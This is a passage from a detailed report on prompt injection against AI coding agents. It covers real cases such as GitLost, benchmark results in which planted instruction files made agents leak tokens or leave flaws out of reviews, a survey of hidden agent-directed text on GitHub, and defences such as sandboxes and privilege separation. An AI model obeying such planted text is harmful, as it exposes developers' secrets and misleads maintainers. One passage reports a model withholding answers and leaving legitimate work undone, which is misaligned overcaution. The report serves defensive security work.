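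Noma demonstrated real access, but only to its own repositories, not those of a real organisation, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reported that the agent published one introductory file from a private repository and one from a public repository. Cross's *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed an attack on a real victim by early September. Such leaks would have appeared as public comments, which makes it less likely that many went unnoticed than if the data had been stolen silently.

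Noma, which sells security for AI agents, called GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Expert Insights focuses more on the workflow's excessive permissions. Both descriptions are fair, because someone had to grant the agent access to private repositories, and the product allowed that access alongside public comments and relied on the model to keep the two separate.

GitHub seems to have treated the problem mainly as a matter of configuration. Forkast reports that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the risky setup but issued no security advisory. GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) explains that agents have read-only access by default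 and that separate jobs do the writing. These protections don't cover jobs that maintainers add themselves or agents given direct write permission. Read-only access wouldn't have stopped GitLost either, because the agent only had to read the private file, and posting comments was part of its job.

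## Why is repository content hard to treat as mere data?

A coding agent needs guidance from the repository to do much of its job. A user who asks it to fix the bug in a particular issue has told it very little. The issue describes what is wrong, a page of documentation explains how to build the program, and another file lists the project's style rules. The agent has to act on all of these, and the user may have written none of them. Having the agent obey only its user and treat everything in the repository as information would be an obvious defence against planted instructions, but it would also stop the agent from using this guidance.

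### Text that an agent should follow

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small project in which a coding agent has to take instructions from repository content. The owner of a Discord game bot has the agent build features that players request. The bot files each request as a GitHub issue, which the agent uses as its specification. One issue asked for a new command and also, in text that GitHub doesn't display, for a backdoor that would give the requesting player a secret advantage. The owner needs the agent to act on requests in issues, but if it followed all of them, it would build the backdoor.

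The agent therefore has to judge which instructions each author is entitled to give, as well as separate instructions from data. A stranger may report a bug but may not decide what a security review overlooks. Even a project's lead developer, who may set its coding rules, has no right to spend visitors' money. Nakibly and Babo found one project whose lead developer had hidden an instruction in its introductory file telling visitors' agents to buy a digital token.

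### Who writes each kind of text

| Content | Who can write it | How the harness usually treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md | Project members, or anyone in a pull request | As guidance to follow, loaded before work starts |
| Documentation | The same people | As information, when the agent opens it |
| Source code and tests | The same people, plus the authors of any packages the project uses | As information, or as a program if the agent runs it |
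| Issues, pull requests and comments | On most public projects, anyone with an account | As information, or as part of the request if a pipeline copies them there |
| Tool output, such as logs and web pages | Whoever controls the program, page or server | As information, added after a tool call |

The same file can deserve different levels of trust in different versions of a project. Maintainers control the instruction file in the accepted version, but a pull request can contain a new or altered one with the same name. Who is threatened also depends on whose agent is reading. Nakibly and Babo point out that maintainers write a project's introductory file and visitors' agents read it, whereas anyone can write an issue and the maintainers' own agents read it. An attack through an issue therefore threatens the project, while one through the introductory file threatens its visitors.

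Tool output is particularly hard to classify because it often contains text that someone else wrote. Isbarov and colleagues tested a pipeline in which an agent receives failure logs and repairs the failing tests. The project's own systems produce the logs, but a contributor who writes a test can choose the text of its error message. When the researchers planted an instruction this way from the owner's account, the agent followed it in all five runs. The same attempt failed from an outsider's account only because GitHub's rules kept the job from starting.

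Plug-ins add more text that the agent trusts. According to Red Hat (2026), the skill files in a Claude Code plug-in, which describe how to do particular jobs, become part of the model's instructions. A plug-in can also connect the agent to an outside server, whose owner can change what it returns without changing anything a reviewer could see in the repository. Even a reviewer who reads the files carefully may miss the danger. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection.

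### Reading a text and obeying it

An agent has to read a planted instruction before it can obey it. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured the two steps separately. They planted an instruction in the introductory files of 100 open-source projects and asked an agent to explain what each project did. The attack success rate is then

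attack success rate = *R* × *C*

where *R* is the share of runs in which the agent opened the file, and *C* is the share of those runs in which it carried out the instruction. In the simplest projects, *R* was 92.1% and *C* was 47.6%, for an attack success rate of 44%. In the projects with the most complex structure, *R* was 86.0% and *C* was 30.6%, for a rate of about 26%. The agent nearly always read the file, as it should when someone asks what a project does, so most of the difference came from how often it obeyed.

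Day and colleagues suggest that agents working in complex projects treat planted text as code instead of instructions. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment very well, because the planted text was always in the documentation. Structurally complex projects probably differ from simple ones in other ways too.

For an instruction file, *R* is 1 because the harness loads the file automatically. The agent's trust in such a file makes it dangerous, but defenders can use that trust too. When Day and colleagues added an instruction file with a rule against running scripts found in the repository, the success rate of attacks through the introductory file fell from 25.7% to 10.2%, with 1,000 runs in each condition. They tested only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, so current agents may behave differently. They also expect that an attacker who knew about the rule could get around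 it.

### GitInject's tests on real pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to find out how much the route matters in real pipelines. For each run, it creates a temporary repository on GitHub, installs a pipeline with an agent, submits a contribution that contains an attack, and checks how the pipeline responds. The researchers tried eleven kinds of attack on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each combination of attack and model five times.

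Some attacks were meant to obtain an access token or another secret. Others were meant to get a flawed change past the reviewer, list the owner's private repositories or run up the owner's bill. GitInject checked most outcomes directly on GitHub. For the attacks on the agent's judgment, a language model decided whether the review had missed the flaw, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand.

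Attacks produced very different results in real pipelines than in simulations. GitInject compared its real pipelines with three tests that only simulate an agent's tools, using 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen attacks worked in the real pipelines. The best simulation predicted four of them and wrongly predicted that eight others would work, while the other two predicted none. None of the simulations reproduced the credentials that an agent can reach in a real pipeline or the restrictions that block some attacks.

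The next table shows how many attacks succeeded against each model. On GitHub, every attack either worked in all five runs or failed in all five.

| Model | Through a pull request or issue | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
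| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The clearest evidence comes from paired comparisons that kept the model, pipeline and planted text the same and changed only the route. The instruction file succeeded where the pull request failed in ten of 14 pairs, and both routes succeeded in the other four. These pairs cover only the seven models on which an instruction file had succeeded. Including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on which both routes failed, makes it ten of 18 pairs. The pull request never succeeded where the instruction file failed.

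In one of these attacks, which needed no password or command, a pull request added a security feature with a subtle flaw. Claude noticed the flaw when it reviewed the change normally. When the researchers added an instruction file that narrowed the scope of the review, Claude followed it and left the flaw out of its report. The instruction wasn't suspicious in itself, because many honest projects also limit what a reviewer should comment on.

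The results held up when the researchers reworded the attacks. They had another model write ten new versions of each of two attacks on Sonnet 4.5, and all of them worked through the instruction file and none through the pull request. Attacks through the instruction file also worked every time on two other platforms, GitLab and Hugging Face. But on Hugging Face, the attack in the pull request text also obtained the access token in all five runs, although the same text had failed on GitHub and GitLab. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent treats both kinds of text as equally trustworthy, but they didn't confirm this.

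The table leaves out the attack that used oversized text to increase the owner's bill, which worked against all four companies' agents. Even a refusal cost the owner $0.32, because a model has to process text before it can reject it. Separating instructions from data would not remove that cost.

The Gemini results come from a riskier setup than Google's default. Isbarov and colleagues changed a setting so that pull requests from outsiders could start a job with access to the project's secrets. Google's documentation allows this change but warns about it. They told the companies about the flaws before publishing, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

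### The harness's share of the blame

An attack through an instruction file begins before the model makes any decision. To review a pull request, the pipeline downloads the contributor's version of the project. The harness finds an instruction file in that version and loads it as guidance from the project's owner, although no maintainer has accepted it. Anthropic's pipeline agent also instructed the model to "always read and follow" the file. A model that obeys the file is treating it as its developers trained it to treat text at that level of trust.

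A harness could refuse to load instruction files from a version that nobody has accepted, and workflow settings can block some of these attacks. But developers can't just stop agents from trusting instruction files, because agents need to follow the project's real rules. The number of files to protect is also growing. During the study, agents moved from loading plain text files to loading custom commands and tools, which Isbarov and colleagues identify as possible attack routes but did not test.

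Whether the attack works still depends on the model. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted instruction files that had fooled older models from the same companies. These newer models may have recognised the requests as harmful despite the misleading label, but the experiment doesn't show why they resisted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both instruction files, so newer models aren't always safer. Recognising harmful requests is also a poor defence when a planted rule looks like one an honest maintainer might write.

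### Why zero out of five doesn't show safety

Five failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, zero successes in five runs is consistent with a true success rate as high as 43.4%. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. The chance that it fails five times in a row is

(1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 59%

so a test of five runs would miss it more often than not. A real attacker can open more than five pull requests.

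Repeated runs on GitHub always agreed, which suggests that luck played a small part in the results. But it also means that repeating the same text reveals little about how the model would respond to different text. The zeros for Opus 4.7 show that particular attacks failed in particular pipelines. Khan's demonstration on Cline showed that a resistant model can still follow an instruction that someone has chosen because it works.

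### Hidden text for agents on GitHub

GitInject measures what researchers can make an agent do, but not how often anyone tries. To find out, Nakibly and Babo searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, dated August 2025 to September 2026, for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that agents receive. Two language models filtered the results, the researchers removed text from projects' own templates, and people checked the remaining 5,251 items.

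They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI agents, or about 16 per million items. Most of it wasn't hostile.

| Purpose | Cases | Usual authors | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | Project members | A note that an agent has claimed a task |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | Members and contributors | A request for reviews in Japanese |
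| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | Members and contributors | A request to leave a section for a person to complete |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | Outsiders | An attempt to steal an access token |

Some of the restrictions protect human oversight. The OpenHands projects, for instance, ask agents not to edit the part of a pull request where a person vouches for the testing. Other projects ask agents to identify themselves, and a few set harmless traps that reveal when a machine wrote a contribution. An agent that ignored all hidden text would ignore these requests too.

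Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, but unevenly spread. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, including four on Google's Gemini CLI. The average rate therefore greatly understates how often a well-known project faces an attack. Of all 43 attacks, 19 sought secrets, 16 tried to make the agent do an unrelated job for the attacker, and eight tried to fake the agent's verdict on an issue or pull request.

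Outsiders posted 30 of the 43 attacks. The other 13 came from the repository owner's account, and 11 of those were identical bait that one person had placed in their own projects to exploit any agent that came to help. The attackers' accounts had a median age of 2.8 years, and some of the attackers were probably security researchers. On 10 November 2026, agents could still read 34 of the attacks, because closing an issue doesn't remove its text.

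The search also shows that wording alone is a poor guide to whether an instruction is an attack. After the researchers removed the template text, the second model labeled 1,019 of the remaining items as attacks, but people confirmed only 32. At least 101 of the rest were projects giving orders to their own agents. The model also mislabeled the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Some of these errors may have other causes, because the model saw only the title and the hidden text, and even a good classifier will raise many false alarms when attacks are this rare. Still, the same order to skip a check can be a legitimate setting if a maintainer wrote it and an attack if a stranger did.

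The name on a post doesn't always show who wrote the text. GitHub copies a project's template into each new issue or pull request, so the project's words appear under the contributor's name. Such text made up 60% of the items the models had flagged.

Nakibly and Babo then tested each of the 43 attacks once on five recent models, using imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model, followed eight of them, and the other four models followed none. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which blocked the attack but also left the legitimate work undone. It still gave no answer in six cases after the researchers removed the hidden text. Small models are a natural choice for agents that process every new issue, so real projects may well use the kind of model that failed this test.

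These counts are lower bounds. The search excluded visible instructions and those in instruction files, and it covered only a sample of comments, where projects' agents do much of their coordination. In new issues and pull requests, such coordination rose from 1.9 cases per million in June 2026 to 10.1 in September.

Using hidden notes to record an approval or a skipped check, as ten projects did, may also create a new weakness, because anyone who can comment could write a similar note. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copy a project's real notes, and they didn't test whether the projects' agents check who wrote a note.

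### Code that runs before the model reads anything

A malicious repository can exploit a coding agent without manipulating its model. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes eight flaws that the company Manifold Security found in seven coding agents. Many agents automatically run Git, the program that records a project's changes, to find out which files have changed. Git reads the project's own settings, which can name another program for Git to run. An agent that opened a malicious project could therefore start an attacker's program with the developer's permissions, outside the sandbox and without asking. In the open-source agent goose, this happened before the agent had contacted its model.

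The attack works only if the developer receives the project with its Git settings intact, for example in a shared archive, because an ordinary download through Git leaves them out. Four of the eight flaws had no fix when Manifold published its findings on 2 September. Older versions of two code editors had a similar weakness in 2021, before coding agents were common. Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup in November 2025 to close one such hole, but Manifold found the same behaviour in a version from June 2026.

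Many agents check whether the developer trusts a project before loading its settings, but that check doesn't always come first. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a flaw in the coding tool Cursor let a project run commands before the check. Cursor fixed the flaw within three days.

Trusting a project can also allow more than developers expect. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that settings in a trusted project could make Codex or Claude Code start a program before the user had typed anything. Codex already required separate approval for one kind of automatic command, but the researchers used a different setting. They advise developers to be as careful about trusting a project as they would be about running its setup script.

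Attackers have used similar methods outside the laboratory. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open malicious projects in an ordinary code editor, which then ran the attackers' code. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a self-spreading program that started itself through seven kinds of configuration file, some belonging to coding agents and others to editors or package installers.

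Plug-ins had a similar problem. Marketplaces list a specific, reviewed version of each plug-in, but *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check that they had installed that version. Whoever controlled a plug-in's repository could substitute different code. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, but Microsoft had not. Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

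These cases don't depend on how likely the model is to follow a planted instruction, so training it to resist manipulation wouldn't help. Auto mode's classifier wouldn't help either, because the model makes no tool call for it to examine. Conventional fixes can work, such as checking a plug-in's version after installing it.

These flaws are a reason to consider a coding agent riskier than a plain chat window, which never opens a project or installs a plug-in, but they aren't evidence that the agent's model is easier to manipulate. They fit the confused deputy problem, since the harness uses the developer's authority to run a stranger's code. The thefts in the CIPR benchmark in which the agent never read the malicious file fall between harness flaws and model manipulation, because the model chose to run the tests.

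## How much does separating privileges help?

Privilege separation means splitting a system so that the part exposed to untrusted content holds little authority. An attacker may still take control of that part, but can't do much with it. In the earlier formula for expected loss, separation lowers *s*, the chance that nothing stops the action resulting from a planted instruction, and *L*, the loss if the action goes through. It doesn't change *f*, the chance that a model follows the instruction.

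Depending on a low *f* is risky. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a prize competition beat all 12. Privilege separation doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker can't defeat it just by wording the attack better.

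### The example of OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. It used to handle each connection in a process with full control of the machine, so a single bug in the code that read incoming data could hand that control to a stranger. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the process in two. An unprivileged child handles all the network traffic, and a privileged monitor does the few jobs that need special authority. A password login works roughly like this:

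1. The child receives a password from the network.
2. It asks the monitor, in a fixed format, to check the password.
3. The monitor confirms that this kind of request is allowed at this stage of the login. If it isn't, the monitor shuts down.
4. The monitor checks the password itself and tells the child only whether it was correct.

The child never holds the valuable secrets. For example, when the server has to prove its identity with a private key, the child can request a signature from the monitor, but not the key.

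After privilege separation, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code ran without special privileges, with no noticeable loss of speed. Provos and colleagues examined five known security holes and found that separation would have contained all of them. One was in an outside library, so checking OpenSSH's own code would not have revealed it. The main remaining weakness is the connection between the child and the monitor, because an attacker who controls the child can send the monitor malformed requests.

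OpenSSH's monitor can be strict because logging in requires only a short list of requests. But a coding agent's most useful request is to run a command, which could do almost anything. Developers therefore have to narrow what the agent can request or limit what any command can access. They can do this at three levels.

| Level | Part exposed to untrusted text | Part that holds authority | What can still go wrong |
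|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Commands inside a sandbox | Software outside the sandbox | Harm inside the sandbox, such as a flaw added to the project |
| Job | A pipeline job without secrets | A second job with the access token | The first job passes on a false or altered result |
| Model | A model without tools | A model with tools that never reads the text | The first model gives a wrong answer |

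### Sandboxed processes

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and processes that a program can reach, regardless of why the model ran it. Sandboxes are particularly useful for coding because, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains, the limits also cover any program that a command starts, such as a project's tests.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* presents Claude Code's sandbox as an alternative to asking the user about every command. The sandbox is off until the user or an administrator turns it on. With the default settings, commands can then work in the current project folder, and Anthropic says a request to reach a new internet domain triggers a prompt. On Linux, the sandbox needs separately installed software. If that software is missing, Claude Code normally shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, but an administrator can make it refuse instead.

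The sandbox also applies only to commands. Anthropic notes that it doesn't restrict built-in tools, connections to outside tool servers or hooks, which are actions that run automatically at set points. A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code's built-in file reader follows separate permission rules, so using the sandbox to keep commands out of a folder doesn't keep the agent out of it. Microsoft found the same kind of gap in Anthropic's pipeline agent. Running all of Claude Code inside one sandbox or container closes the gap. It should also limit the damage from harness flaws like the ones Manifold Security found, in which Git started an attacker's program outside the sandbox.

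Codex, by contrast, runs commands in a sandbox by default. But a sandbox that mainly prevents changes can still let an agent read secrets. In the pipeline that Isbarov and colleagues tested, Codex could read the whole project folder, including a settings file where an earlier step had stored the repository's token. GPT-4o mini, the oldest model they ran in that pipeline, followed an instruction in a pull request and published the token.

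Other ready-made pipelines in the study varied widely in their limits. Anthropic's pull-request reviewer could only view and comment on pull requests, but the company's example for sorting issues had no tool restrictions, and neither did Cline's. Google's pipeline allowed a few simple commands for reading and printing text. It was the only one on GitHub that didn't leave the repository's token on disk, but those commands were still enough to expose the key to the owner's Gemini account. A short list of allowed commands is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can reach.

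### A test of four agents

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well sandboxes work by comparing four general-purpose assistants that run on a user's own machine and can read files, run commands and send messages. A sandbox should stop five of their 16 attacks, such as reading stored passwords or rewriting the agent's own code. They tried each attack up to three times and counted it as successful if any attempt worked. The totals below leave out attacks that didn't apply to a particular agent.

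| Agent | Sandbox during the test | Sandbox attacks that worked | All attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None by default | 5 of 5 | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Around most tools | 1 of 5 | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Switched on for the test | 0 of 5 | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent | 1 of 5 | 11 of 16 |

The three agents with sandboxes stopped most or all of the attacks that sandboxes are meant to stop. IronClaw and NemoClaw each had one gap, caused by small mistakes. However, all four agents revealed one user's data to another and sent messages to people they had no reason to contact. A sandbox around the tools can't prevent leaks between users if the agent keeps their data where any user can ask for it.

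The agents differ in many ways besides sandboxing, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. The results also depended on the model. The main results come from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues ran OpenClaw on GPT-5.5 instead, all five sandbox attacks failed even without a sandbox. They hadn't adapted those attacks to GPT-5.5, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. The gap in IronClaw's sandbox, however, was open to attack with all four models they tried.

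Pirch and colleagues deliberately left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled. Their attacker in the sandbox tests also messaged the agent directly instead of planting text in a file. The results are good evidence that a sandbox can contain a manipulated agent, but they don't show how often sandboxing would protect a developer using Claude Code or Codex.

### Separate jobs

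An automated pipeline can read a contribution in one job and use credentials in another. GitHub already does part of this by withholding the project's stored secrets when a stranger's pull request starts a job in the ordinary way. That protects well against malicious code but less well against a manipulated agent, because the agent still has the job's own token and can use it on the stranger's behalf.

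In a stricter design, the first job can't change anything. It reads the pull request and produces a result, which a second job checks and posts. GitHub's Agentic Workflows are set up this way by default. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't establish "which specific actions are authorized", so the second job needs its own rules about what it will accept.

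Separating jobs helps only if the project also controls everything that passes between them. Cline already had separate jobs for sorting issues and publishing releases, but they shared a cache, which undid the separation. Separate jobs for reading and writing wouldn't have prevented GitLost either, because the reading job could still have passed private text to the writing job to post.

### The dual-model pattern

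Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applies the same idea to models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. Willison describes what happens when a user asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
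2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller stores as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

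If the email contains a planted instruction, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text. The privileged model, which could do serious damage, never sees the email or the summary. The user can still receive a false summary, which Willison warns might persuade them to copy private data to an attacker's website.

The protection disappears if free text crosses from one model to the other. Suppose a developer passes the summary to the privileged model so that the assistant can use it to decide what to do next. The summary may repeat the planted instruction, this time to a model that has tools.

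As an exception, Willison allows the quarantined model to choose from a fixed list of categories, as long as the controller checks that the answer is on the list. A choice among *k* categories carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information. With eight categories, that is at most three bits, too few to hold an instruction, while a 1,000-character summary could hold a detailed one. The attacker can still control which category the quarantined model picks, so the privileged model's response to each of the eight must be safe.

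The pattern suits tasks like sorting issues, where the agent needs only a label from the quarantined model. It works much less well for tasks like fixing bugs, because the agent has to understand the code it is changing, and a privileged model that sees only `$VAR1` can't. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake can let untrusted text through. The quarantined model can also supply a wrong value, such as an attacker's address as the recipient of an email. A later design, CaMeL, targets this weakness.

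### Design patterns for coding

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, extend this approach to six patterns. Their guiding rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They don't think general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

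Besides the dual-model pattern, two of the six seem useful for coding. One is plan-then-execute, where the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A planted instruction can't add a call, but it can still change the content that goes into one. This could work for a routine update, but debugging is harder to plan because each step depends on what the last one revealed.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software or another model then combines the answers. If an agent labeled issues this way, a malicious issue could make its own label wrong but couldn't affect how other issues were labeled.

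Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also work through the case of a general coding agent and consider three designs:

- **The user confirms sensitive actions.** This takes away much of the benefit of automation. A manipulated agent could also write the harmful step into the code and leave the user to run it later.
- **The agent uses only trusted documentation and code when it takes sensitive actions.** This is safer but considerably less useful.
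- **A quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strict list of functions.** The agent sees only this list, in which a function's name might be limited to 30 characters. It loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on.

They call the third design the safest they can consider and think a planted instruction is unlikely to survive the conversion, but they didn't build it or measure how many coding tasks it could complete. The design also protects only against outside material. The agent would still need to read the project's own files in full, and on a public project strangers may have written some of them.

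### Meta's Rule of Two

Microsoft recommends that pipelines follow Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which keeps an agent from combining all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate. Meta modelled the rule partly on Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a warning to browser developers against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same code.

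The limit applies to one session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty context window. If a task needs all three abilities in one session, Meta says the agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check. Some agents can avoid this requirement by switching abilities partway through. For example, an agent could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

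Meta's coding example is an agent that can change a company's internal systems. To stay within the rule, it gives up untrusted input. Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material that the filter may have wrongly excluded. This is practical in a company where employees write most of the text, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that reviews strangers' pull requests.

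An agent like that has to read untrusted input and usually has to post or change something, so the only ability it can give up is access to sensitive systems. Willison first welcomed the rule, but later objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can together cause harm even without private data. This is a serious weakness in the rule for coding agents, since most of them have both. One example is the agent described earlier that prepared a harmful change to a documentation project. Meta acknowledges that following the rule isn't enough on its own and is meant to prevent the worst outcomes.

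### Countermeasures in real pipelines

The patterns and the Rule of Two are design advice, but Isbarov and colleagues measured what some simpler forms of separation achieve. They tested each defence against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and checked whether the agent could still complete five ordinary review tasks, running each attack and task five times. Four of the attacks steal a credential, four mislead the review and one runs up the owner's bill. All nine work without a defence, so the first row is a baseline, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed.

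| Defence | Attacks that still work | Review tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Not storing the checkout credential | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricting tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Removing Markdown files | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination of these three | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Low-cost combination plus an author filter | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Author filter alone | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |

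When the pipeline downloads the project, a step called checkout, it normally leaves the repository's token on disk for later steps to use. Changing a one-line setting to prevent this stopped three of the four thefts without affecting the agent's work, so Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project, with or without an AI agent. The fourth targeted the Gemini key, which the pipeline keeps elsewhere. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four but broke a task that needed the command line.

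Removing Markdown files, the usual format for both instruction files and documentation, stopped the six attacks that used an instruction file. It also removes honest documentation from the review, and it misses instructions in other formats. Restricting tools and removing Markdown files each reduced the number of completed tasks by one, and so did the whole combination, so they probably broke the same task.

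The three measures overlap considerably. Judging by which attacks each one stopped, removing Markdown files and using just one of the other two measures would have let through the same two attacks as using all three. The third measure is still useful as a backup, since attackers may find a way around one of the others.

An author filter runs the agent only for contributors on a trusted list. With the filter, none of the nine attacks succeeded, because they all came from outsiders, whose pull requests the agent no longer reviewed. In these tests, using the filter alone was as secure as combining it with the other measures, and the agent completed one more task. The other measures could still matter if an attacker takes over a trusted contributor's account or if the project already contains a malicious instruction file. However, the filter doesn't suit a project that wants automatic reviews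 of outsiders' pull requests, because it prevents those reviews.

The samples are small enough that each review task accounts for 20 percentage points, and nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. The results are more useful for showing which kinds of attack each measure stops than for predicting how many attacks would get through.

### Why a misled review survives

Restricting tools stopped every theft but none of the four attacks on the agent's judgment. The agent has to run a command or read a file to steal a token, and the harness can block either action. But an attacker who wants to mislead a review only needs the agent to leave a flaw out of its report. That involves no forbidden tool call, and the harness can't block report writing because it is the agent's job.

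OpenSSH doesn't have this problem, because its monitor can check a password without trusting the child process. A pipeline has no equally simple way to check that the agent's review has found every flaw. If it did, it could use that method to review the code without the agent.

Isbarov and colleagues also tested advisory-only permissions, under which the agent can comment on a pull request but can't merge it. All nine attacks still achieved their original goals. The limit prevents the agent from merging a flawed change by itself, which may be the most important protection for the project's users. But a maintainer who trusts the misleading review may merge the change anyway, much as a person might act on bad advice from a chat assistant.

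Removing the planted instruction file stopped three of the four misleading reviews, because the agent never read the false guidance. The fourth came from the text of the pull request, which a reviewer has to read. A second review by a different model might catch some of the missed flaws, but that model would have to read the same text and might be just as easy to mislead.

### The costs of separation

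Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance". Each new ability needs configuring, and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Blocking the network prevents many data thefts, but it also gets in the way of some coding work, because setting up a project often means downloading packages from the internet.

People are tempted to widen a sandbox when it blocks something they need. Claude Code lets the user approve access outside the sandbox, which brings back the permission prompts that the sandbox was meant to reduce. The University of Vermont's guide warns that Claude Code combines sandbox rules from different places, and that permission to read a file overrides a ban on reading it, so users can undo some of an administrator's restrictions. When auto mode starts, it suspends the broadest standing permissions that users have granted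 for convenience, but Anthropic admits that its list of such permissions will never be complete.

A strict sandbox can therefore protect people less than a looser one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 90% of harmful actions go through without a sandbox and 10% with a strict one, but people turn the strict one off in a third of their sessions. The average is then

⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 90% ≈ 37%

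A looser sandbox that lets 20% of attacks through, but that people turn off in only 5% of sessions, would let through 23.5% on average. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents should be secure by default, because we can't expect ordinary users to understand the settings. The default also has to leave enough room for normal work, or people will change it.

The drawbacks of separating privileges are smallest for agents with one narrow job. A maintainer can work out what an issue-sorting agent needs, remove all other access and leave the settings alone for months. A developer's own agent may install packages in the morning and debug a private service in the afternoon, so its limits need frequent changes, and each change risks allowing too much.

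## Can an agent track where its information came from?

A fixed sandbox's limits have to suit everything an agent might do in a session. Provenance tracking lets the limits change with what the agent has read. The harness records where each piece of data came from and uses this to decide what the data may influence. An agent could then edit code freely on its user's instructions until it opens a stranger's pull request.

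The main technique is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* divides it into three steps: label every piece of data, carry each label over to anything derived from that data, and check the labels before each tool call.

### Labels and the rule for combining them

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label shows who could have influenced it, and in the simplest version is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may see it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. If *i* is the integrity label and *R* the set of permitted readers, then

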